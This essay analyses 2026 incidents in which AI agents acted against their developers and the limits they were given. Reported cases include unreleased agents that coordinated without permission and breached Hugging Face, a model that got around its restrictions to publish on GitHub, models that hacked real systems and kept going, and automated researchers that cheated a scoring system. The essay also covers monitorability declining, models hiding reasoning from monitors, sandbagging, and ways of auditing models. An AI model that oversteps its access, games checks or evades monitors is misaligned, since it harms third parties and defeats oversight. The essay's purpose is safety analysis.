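Altman judged the Hugging Face break-in the most serious. OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible, so a safety check at release would never have taken place. The model's agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also compromised credentials on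 four other platforms, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI had early warnings. One of its teams noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what was going on. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI took another three days to discover that its agents were responsible.

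The long-horizon model did much less damage. It was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to report its results only on the company's Slack. It spent an hour getting around its restrictions, then posted its results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Other contestants used its method in their entries, so outsiders arguably gained from the leak. The case still matters because the model was doing AI research, which is what a lab would want from a research-level system. OpenAI's earlier models had stopped when they met the same restrictions. The company paused internal access to the model, added monitoring of whole sessions, and said in July that it had seen no serious evasion since restoring access.

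Anthropic told its models during hacking exercises that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. In the worst incident, Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 had also recognised that its target was real but carried on. Newer models might behave better, but Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

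Neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything, and Anthropic had only looked because of OpenAI's disclosure. In August it found a fourth case, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet while the institute was testing it. This time, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

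Much less is public about the Medicare case. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed it on 24 September, and the 84-day delay means the breach happened by early July. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed sites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Albanese told reporters that agents had accessed information without authorisation in "dozens" of cases, according to News' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026).

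In the same week, OpenAI said that 53 images that ChatGPT users had supplied had ended up on image-hosting sites. These users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, which suggests that the leak happened in training. If so, an unreleased model harmed ChatGPT users who had never used it.

During the September training run, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

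For Google and Meta, the evidence is less specific. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documents 44 incidents across the major developers in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, for instance by leaving a test environment or inventing results. The incidents come from public reports, private disclosures by companies and METR's own tests, so they are not a list of harms to outsiders. METR concluded in the report that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start a small unauthorised operation, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it running against a determined effort to stop it (summarised in METR's *Progress Report*, 2026).

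### What the record can show

Unreleased models have harmed outsiders, as the Hugging Face case shows. This confirms what the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

The incidents don't prove that releasing those models would have been safer. Labs run the same kinds of hacking test on models they plan to sell, so the tests would have created much the same danger either way. Two of the models also had users outside the lab by the time the incidents became public, so it would be misleading to count their behaviour under test as a failure of unreleased models only. Anthropic had offered Mythos 5 to vetted partners in June, and GPT-5.6 Sol was on general release by late August.

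Safeguards make the comparison harder still. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off many of their usual protections to measure what the underlying models could do. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the kind of exercise that led to the Hugging Face attack. With the instructions and software used in ChatGPT, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100.

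This is the closest to a controlled comparison in the 2026 evidence, but it covers only one kind of exercise, and nobody outside OpenAI has reported repeating it. If the result holds more widely, much of the danger came from how the lab ran its models, and a lab could reduce that danger by using more of its public safeguards internally. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying the incident closely, and the same monitors might do worse against unfamiliar behaviour.

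*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that some at OpenAI regard the Hugging Face incident as a one-off caused by unusual testing and an unreleased model. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, because the models keep finding routes that nobody anticipated. The GitHub case supports their doubts, since it didn't depend on an exercise in which the model was told to break into something.

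That report's total of tens of thousands of incidents under investigation may be less alarming than it sounds. It includes failed attempts and tests in which researchers tried to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents caused no known harm. Labs also run many tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs on tasks that it could not solve any other way, and at that rate a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

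The incident rate calculated from Anthropic's figures depends heavily on the denominator. Its July review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, even though the four incidents include the three from July. Neither rate measures the risk from a model in everyday use.

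Reporting is uneven as well. Transformer found that OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened and two months after celebrating the same model's success in mathematics. It also quotes Mackenzie Arnold as saying that the Hugging Face attack apparently wouldn't count as a reportable incident under California, New York or Illinois law. A company that never searches its records will have nothing to report and will look safer than one that does search. METR did search its own evaluations, and an initial scan found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

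### The data that would settle it

The most useful figure would be incidents per hour of agent use, reported separately for training, testing, internal work, vetted customers and the public. Counting per hour is better than counting per run or transcript, because an agent that works for a week has far more chances to go wrong than one that answers a single question. The record of each incident would need to include which safeguards were on, what the agent was allowed to do, how serious the harm was, and how long it took someone to notice.

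Other industries already collect this kind of data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems record near misses as well as accidents so that investigators can study single cases and look for patterns. In July 2026, METR called for AI companies to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

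A lab would have to look at totals as well as rates. Suppose its internal agents cause 10 incidents in a million hours, and its public ones cause 20 in 100 million hours. Internal use has 50 times as many incidents per hour, but public use has twice as many in total. The comparison would be fairest if both groups used the same model for similar work, since labs often give their internal agents harder tasks and wider permissions.

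A lab should count misuse by people separately from misbehaviour by agents, because an agent that faithfully helps a criminal hasn't exceeded its instructions. Rates would also be of little use for judging the rarest events. A lab that has never had its weights stolen can't estimate the risk of theft from its own record, and would have to have people try to break in to test its security.

Labs probably already have most of the data they need on the more common incidents. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for a handful of cases, so it could presumably also sort the transcripts by type of deployment and add up the hours for each.

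## How long a lead lasts and how fast it grows

Keeping a model private can help a lab stay ahead, though it may not make the model safer. The lab's researchers build the next model with help from this one, while researchers elsewhere can use only the models that are for sale.

A lab's lead is the time a rival would need, at its current pace, to reach the capability the lab has now. A lab with a two-year lead could spend a year on safety research and still be first, while one with a six-week lead might not have time to finish a serious audit. Different assumptions about the lead partly explain why people who agree about the dangers disagree about what a lab should do. Those who want a lab to pause alone are relying on a long lead, while those who favor an early handoff assume a lead of a few months.

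A lead may also grow if the lab uses its private model to speed up its own research. If the speed-up is large, exclusive use becomes more tempting for the lab and more dangerous for everyone else. The lab loses little by releasing a model that speeds up research only slightly.

### What the labs report

*Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He wrote on 5 September that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI would ship some of what it had planned for mid-2027 at its developer conference instead. But he was talking about a company's products, and OpenAI had begun selling Astra two days earlier. Training a better model also takes experiments, which faster coding does little to shorten.

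Most of the other figures describe how much the labs' staff use AI or how productive they feel. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them, and OpenAI added more in November.

| Measure | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent time | OpenAI | 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday, mid-August 2026 |
| Share of model research that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 |
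| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | Up about eightfold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
| Staff's own estimate of their speed-up | Anthropic | About 4 times, April 2026 |
| Technical workers' own estimate of their speed-up | METR | 1.4 to 2 times, early 2026 |
| Tasks of four to eight hours that agents finish unaided | OpenAI | 35% in October 2026, up from 13% in March |

Only METR's survey comes from outside the labs, and it too relies on people judging their own productivity.

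### Why more activity isn't faster progress

A count of agent time treats eight hours spent on a dead end the same as eight hours spent finding a serious bug. Lines of code have the same problem, since a model can write many that nobody needs. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August, but its computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't explain the whole increase.

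Even useful work may only move the bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more, human review became the constraint at Anthropic. This illustrates Amdahl's law: the time taken by the other parts of a process limits how much speeding up one part can help. Suppose researchers spent 40% of their time writing code, and agents made that part eight times faster. A 100-day project would then take 65 days, 5 for the code and 60 for everything else, so research would go about 1.5 times as fast.

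OpenAI's success rates come closer to measuring progress, but they vary widely by task. Between August and October, agents needed no help with 79% of the training runs they monitored, but only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

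One of OpenAI's surveys allows a rough estimate of the speed-up. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team or, in a separate question, 30% of the team's computing power.

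If output depended only on staff, 60 people with agents would match 100 without them, so the agents would be worth a speed-up of about 1.7 times. If it depended only on computing power, the speed-up would be about 1.4 times. Research needs both, which lowers the estimate. If output is proportional to staff^0.41 × computing power^0.59, losing 40% of the staff reduces output as much as losing 30% of the computing power, and the agents are worth a speed-up of only about 1.2 times.

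These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, but they suggest a speed-up far below the 3.1 days of agent work. They also put OpenAI just short of the lower threshold that Clymer and colleagues proposed, at which losing the agents would hurt more than losing half the staff.

The models' own test results would be better evidence. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, whereas a strong feedback loop should have made it accelerate. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rate has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster if the two versions are comparable.

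METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. That looks quite different, but the figures may be compatible, because a lab that starts behind can speed up a lot without making the overall frontier advance much faster.

None of these figures shows how much of the change AI caused. METR (2026) pointed out in July that any estimate of this must also account for human research and training compute. METR called acceleration a lagging measure, because the speedup appears only once a lab has built the better model. Research inside a lab could therefore speed up for months before the index showed it.

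### Research that has no score

Agents already beat experts at some AI research tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model quickly. But researchers also have to decide which question to pursue and when to give up on an approach, without a score to guide them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on these decisions.

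The test used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 in model credits, more credits for graphics chips, and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

The reviewers scored one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering without help. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the team, says some of the research directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers. But the agents dismissed those ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts,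 the agents added caveats and carried on. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. But two papers are a small sample, and reviewers who have spent months on a question may prefer their own approach.

Both companies have also released stronger models since. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, but Infobae reports that they developed some of the ideas for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights. So Kirgis and colleagues give fairly good evidence that the agents of summer 2026 couldn't choose research directions well, but weaker evidence about later agents.

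### Whether the gains feed on themselves

A lead would grow much faster if each improvement in AI made the next one easier. Cunningham and colleagues work out when that would happen. In their basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and the research produces better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no extra staff or training compute, if:

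(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while staff and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. They put the capability gained from better algorithms at 6.5, based on how scores on Epoch's index rise with training compute. The remaining term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

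Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes Anthropic's staff four times as productive, the productivity gain is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold.

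The fourfold figure comes from the staff themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

Other changes to the calculation would make a self-sustaining loop look more likely. The calculation spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, but much of it probably came late. If all of it came in the last eight points, each of those was worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve, and it would fall to about 7% if the threefold yearly improvement were replaced with the tenfold estimate from 2026 that the paper lists. So the calculation can't rule out a self-sustaining loop, but it does make it harder to argue that one was clearly under way by September.

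Bottlenecks could also weaken the loop after it starts. By one estimate the paper cites, 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Cleverer agents would still have to wait for those experiments. Some improvements also have a limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, agents can at most double the code's speed.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever it is good at and then stalls until it can help with the rest. A lab in a spurt might mistake a few exceptional months for a permanent advantage, and its rivals could catch up while it was stalled. But the researchers also warn that even a small gap in technical skill between companies could become a large one if progress accelerated.

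### How far ahead the leaders are

Public data suggest that the leading labs are close together. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that in March, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481, which means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 53% of the time. But votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of which model is better at AI research.

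Release dates give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it 104 days later, and OpenAI's o3 retook it 16 days later. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview just as quickly in April 2026.

The index is too imprecise to measure such short leads reliably. Epoch's 90% interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 4.7 points wide, which is about four months of progress at 14 points a year.

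According to Epoch, open-weight models are further behind, historically by three to seven months. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024, though a leaderboard percentage doesn't convert neatly into months.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic had three by October, so its real lead could be longer than its release dates suggest. It could also be shorter, if its rivals were holding back better models. A lab that wanted to pause for as long as its lead allowed would have to guess how long its lead was.

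### What a four-month lead would buy

Suppose a lab is four months ahead and uses its new system alone for three months. During that time its research goes 1.5 times as fast as normal, while its rival continues at the normal pace. The lab makes 4.5 months' worth of progress and the rival makes 3, so the lead grows to 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 months.

If the lab then stopped, its rival would need 5.5 months to catch up at the normal pace. If the rival also reached 1.5 times that pace, it would need about 3.7 months (5.5 ÷ 1.5). The table repeats the calculation with no speed-up and with a doubled pace.

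| Lab's pace for three months | Lead afterwards, and longest stop if the rival stays at normal pace | Longest stop if the rival reaches 1.5 times | Progress the lab makes in the three months, at normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 2.7 months | 3 months' worth |
| 1.5 times | 5.5 months | 3.7 months | 4.5 months' worth |
| Double | 7 months | 4.7 months | 6 months' worth |

Even doubling the normal pace gives the lab a lead of only seven months, well short of the years that some safety plans call for. At 1.5 times the normal pace, the lab adds a month and a half to its lead, but its models advance by 4.5 months' worth of normal progress, which safety research then has to catch up with. A lab that mainly wanted time for safety might do better to stop immediately and use its four-month lead, unless the stronger models made safety research much faster.

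The example also overstates how fast the lab's lead grows, because it assumes that the rival gets no help from AI. Rivals can buy access to public models, and Liberty cites a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude. The lead grows according to how much faster the lab works than its rival, so if public models let the rival work 1.4 times as fast, three months of exclusive use would add only 0.3 months of progress to the lead.

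Liberty discusses whether a lab's private lead compounds faster than its advances spread to rivals. A lab that always had a better model in-house than its rivals could buy would keep some advantage after every release. If it progressed faster than they did by 10% of the normal rate, its lead would grow by 1.2 months' worth of normal progress a year. If the difference were 50%, the lead would grow by six months' worth a year, and no rival would be close after two or three years.

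Releasing the system immediately would remove that advantage if rivals could use it for their own research. Both companies would then work at 1.5 times the normal pace, and the rival could close the original gap in 2.7 months. If the lab waited three months before releasing, the rival would need 3.7 months after the release to catch up. Three months of exclusive use therefore adds about one month to the lead in this example, or a little more if release also lets rivals train on the system's answers. But the lab would give up three months of sales, which could have paid for more chips.

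Theft would shorten the lead far more. A thief who copied the weights at the end of the three months would have the lab's capability at once, cutting the lead from 5.5 months to almost nothing. With fewer chips than the lab, the thief would run fewer copies and progress more slowly, but the lab could no longer stop without letting the thief overtake it.

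## Can a lab know that its system is trustworthy?

A lab can use its lead to test the system, but it has to decide which results would justify trusting the system. Release, internal use and handoff all depend on how the system will behave when a failure would do serious harm, while most of the lab's evidence comes from situations in which a failure would have done little harm.

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. Goal alignment is whether a model tries to do what people ask of it. Value alignment is whether it acts on sound principles when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or when someone is trying to mislead it. A lab can measure goal alignment on ordinary tasks, but value alignment is much harder to test because it matters most in situations the model has never encountered.

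A model that passes every test may still have learned a habit that fails in new conditions, as a driver who has only known dry roads may brake badly on ice. More varied tests help reveal such habits. They help much less if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, because the lab then learns little about how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test.

### Behavioural tests

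The simplest evidence comes from giving the model a task and watching what it does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra, describes a simulation that used more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. In it, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such tests can also lead a lab to hold a model back. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, according to a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

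Even a very large test can't rule out rare failures. If a lab ran 54,000 tests and saw no sabotage, it could be 95% confident that the true rate on such tasks was below about 1 in 18,000 (3 ÷ 54,000). Its agents could still commit sabotage about 55 times in a million similar tasks. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the model can't tell the difference.

OpenAI's long-horizon model shows how the first of these assumptions can fail. When staff began using it in 2026, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. The company concluded that tests should match real use in the kind of work and its length. It built new tests from the incidents and found that improving scores on them led to safer behaviour in real use. That is good evidence that the new tests measured something important, but OpenAI could write them only after the model had misbehaved.

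### Reading the chain of thought

A monitor, usually another AI model, can read a model's written reasoning and look for an intention to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than watching only what the model does. Reading the reasoning can also help explain good behaviour. A model that refuses to steal a password because it thinks theft is wrong deserves more trust than one that refuses because it suspects it is being tested.

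The method works because a model needs its written reasoning to solve hard problems, and because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish that reasoning directly. Pachocki acknowledges that the method covers only part of the problem, since a model may have bad tendencies it can act on without writing anything down.

Researchers call the reliability of such checks monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) proposed tests so that developers could track it from one model to the next. OpenAI staff had known for some time that monitorability might not last. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki and several colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile" in a paper they co-wrote in 2025.

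Before Astra, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had difficulty deliberately shaping their own reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that can't do this will have trouble hiding a bad intention. According to Forkast, the score on OpenAI's measure of this ability rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's report on Astra as finding a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which was lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

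These results fit Pachocki's warning that models are getting better at managing their own reasoning. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could deliberately do badly on tests and complete some sabotage tasks without the monitors noticing. OpenAI notes that the model was following instructions, and that it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in the company's other tests. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

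Astra may therefore be both better behaved than Sol and harder to check. OpenAI says Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If the flags in the coding simulation came partly from reading that reasoning, some of the apparent improvement could be misbehavior that went unnoticed. A lab would need a test that doesn't rely on the reasoning to find out.

Astra's design adds to the concern because the model can do more work before it writes anything. It passes its internal state through the same layers several times, a technique known as recurrent depth or looped Transformers. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried mainly about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

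The reasoning of unreleased models may already be harder to read. Mills reports, from unnamed sources, that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for their monitors. Mills gives no figures or examples, so this is weaker evidence than OpenAI's tests, but it concerns more capable models.

### Looking inside the model

OpenAI concluded from the Astra results that labs need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One way is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside the network. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the internal activity that accompanies a certain kind of behaviour. The probe can raise an alert even if the model writes nothing suspicious.

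Probes are already the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When the company replayed the Hugging Face incident, it tested all the layers together, so we can't tell from the result how much the probes contributed.

A probe is also limited by its training examples. Researchers can train it on thousands of cases of a model trying to get round a restriction, but they have no confirmed examples of a research-level system secretly planning to corrupt its successor. *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from Anthropic's alignment team, adds that some information is lost when researchers translate complicated internal activity into a concept such as "goal". The essay is still fairly hopeful about these methods. Under favourable conditions in an earlier Anthropic exercise, several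 of them revealed facts about a model's alignment that ordinary testing did not readily show.

### Repeated audits during training

Since none of these methods is reliable enough alone, the essay combines many of them in a trial-and-error procedure, which a lab planning a handoff could use on the successor. The name comes from the barriers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutters. The procedure has seven steps:

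1. The lab starts with a pretrained model.
2. It trains the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, using roughly today's methods.
3. At several points along the way, it audits the model with many methods in parallel, including interpretability and unusual prompts that take the model out of its role as an assistant.
4. If an audit finds a warning sign, the lab looks for the cause, for example by reading training logs or testing earlier versions of the model.
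5. It rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes what seems to have gone wrong and tries again.
6. It repeats this until the audits find nothing, or changes its plans if it keeps failing in the same way.
7. It begins to use the model, both internally and outside, but keeps monitoring it. A serious new warning sign sends the lab back to step 4.

Anthropic had already done a small version of this with Claude 3.7. It tested partly trained versions and found signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. It then changed the training, which partly fixed the problem.

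The plan assumes that the lab will reach a model with no warning signs after a fairly small number of rounds, and that such a model is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic thinks that roughly six well-built methods would be enough. How much each method adds depends on whether they fail independently. If six audits each miss half of all dangerous models, 1 in 64 of those models gets past all six when the misses are independent, and half do when every audit misses the same models.

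Repeated attempts create another problem. Suppose half of a lab's attempts produce a well-aligned model, and the audits pass every good model and catch 90% of the bad ones. About 9% of the models that pass will be bad. If only one attempt in twenty produces a good model, about 66% of the models that pass will be bad, even though the audits are the same. A lab that succeeds after many failures should therefore trust the result less than one that succeeds at the first attempt. The essay also warns that each round may favour models that get past these particular audits. According to the essay, thousands of rounds are plausible if the lab has built all its methods very well, but a handful could be too many if it has only two or three methods.

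The lab can test its audits by having a separate team build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past them. If the model passes, the audits need to be improved. The lab learns less if the audits catch it, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

Anthropic accepts that this approach mostly gives up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety. It also expects the approach to start failing once models reason about AI safety much better than humans do, since they might evade the audits in ways no human tester would think of. A system that matches top human researchers would be near the upper limit of what the approach covers, and its successor might be beyond that limit.

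### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that AI could help with alignment comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an August study carried out largely at Anthropic. In the study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading earlier research, proposing ways to train a small open-weight model, and sharing their results. Each training attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip.

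The agents tried to improve three to five safety tests at once. On each test, the researchers measured how far the new model closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Going from 60% to 80%, for instance, closed half the gap. The researchers combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing only the easiest one. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

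The agents reduced all ten problems. For every problem, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a test they had never seen, and a selection of the leading methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Most also did better in audits by Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people couldn't try out an idea and revise it, while each of the agents' winning results was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. Perhaps more surprisingly, starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their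 performance.

A smaller experiment came closer to what a lab would do with a research-level system. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing alignment training for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training. The score covers only the same ten problems, so it doesn't mean that Sonnet nearly matched Anthropic's alignment work as a whole.

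A monitor caught 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. Most involved agents resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, though a few agents tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of these cases became a reported result. But the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

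All ten problems had tests before the agents started, which probably made them much easier than the problems that matter most for handoff. An agent can try 150 ways of reducing flattery because it gets a score for each one, but it has no score to improve for a danger nobody has noticed. A failure that appears only after days of independent work would take days to test for, so progress would be slower even if researchers knew what to look for. Worse, a scheming model would try to get a good score on any test it recognised, so a better score could mean either that the training had worked or that the model had become more careful to hide its scheming.

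### What a safety case would contain

A safety case combines all this evidence into one argument about a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to other safety-critical industries. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

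The technical part of the case would cover three subjects. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* give the details:

- On training, the lab would show that it had looked for and repaired tasks that reward cheating. It would track how often the model recognises tests, with a limit above which the run can't continue. The automated graders would not see the model's reasoning.
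- On containment, the lab would attack its own restricted environments, using versions of the model from the same training run. It would keep records of what the agents did in a form that nobody could alter.
- On monitoring, the lab would show that it could catch the known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody answered an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

Someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument, estimate the risk separately, and write a dissent report, to which the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the claims. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermined the case, the lab would immediately start pausing all the affected runs. After a serious incident, it would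 publish its findings.

The individual veto and the dissent report are useful because they let one doubtful person slow things down, but everyone with a veto works for the company. thezvi doubted the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully carried it out. OpenAI said in November that it had introduced safety cases.

The September guidelines cover only training, not internal or external deployment. A case for a research-level system would also have to cover the work the system does. The lab would need to show that the system couldn't secretly corrupt the next model, and that people could detect an attempt. The lab would also have to say which pieces of evidence the system had produced, and check the most important ones without the system's help.

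### How much proof each choice needs

A lab can argue that its system couldn't do serious damage even if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. The first argument depends on restrictions and monitoring, which people can test by attacking them and then repair. The second depends on alignment, for which the evidence is much weaker. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment. It relies more on alignment as the model gets wider access.

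| Choice | What the lab has to show | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal use | Staff can stop the system before it does serious harm | Attempts to break out, shutdown drills, tests of the monitors |
| Internal use for AI research | The system also can't corrupt its successor unnoticed | Expert review of training changes, exercises with planted sabotage |
| Staged release | Safeguards work against hostile users, and the model behaves well in settings the lab doesn't control | Jailbreak testing, incident rates at each earlier stage |
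| Restarting after a pause | The lab has fixed the problem that caused the pause | Tests chosen before the pause began |
| Handoff | The system will keep behaving well when nobody checks its decisions, and so will its successors | Audits that rely on different methods, a long record of good judgement, evidence about its motives |

If governments or outside auditors are involved, the lab has to show the same things, but with evidence that someone who distrusts the lab can check.

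A lab can't reuse its case for limited internal use to justify a handoff, because much of that case depends on restrictions that a handoff removes. If an agent has caused no harm for a year while monitors watched everything it did, this may show that the monitors worked, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent would do without them.

The system's successors also need to be trustworthy. If each generation has a 5% chance of turning out untrustworthy without anyone noticing, the chance of getting through ten generations without this happening is about 60% (0.95^10). Greenblatt hopes that each generation would make the next one safer, which would shrink the risk at each step and could keep the total low. But a lab would need evidence for that too, and it can't get much before the handoff.

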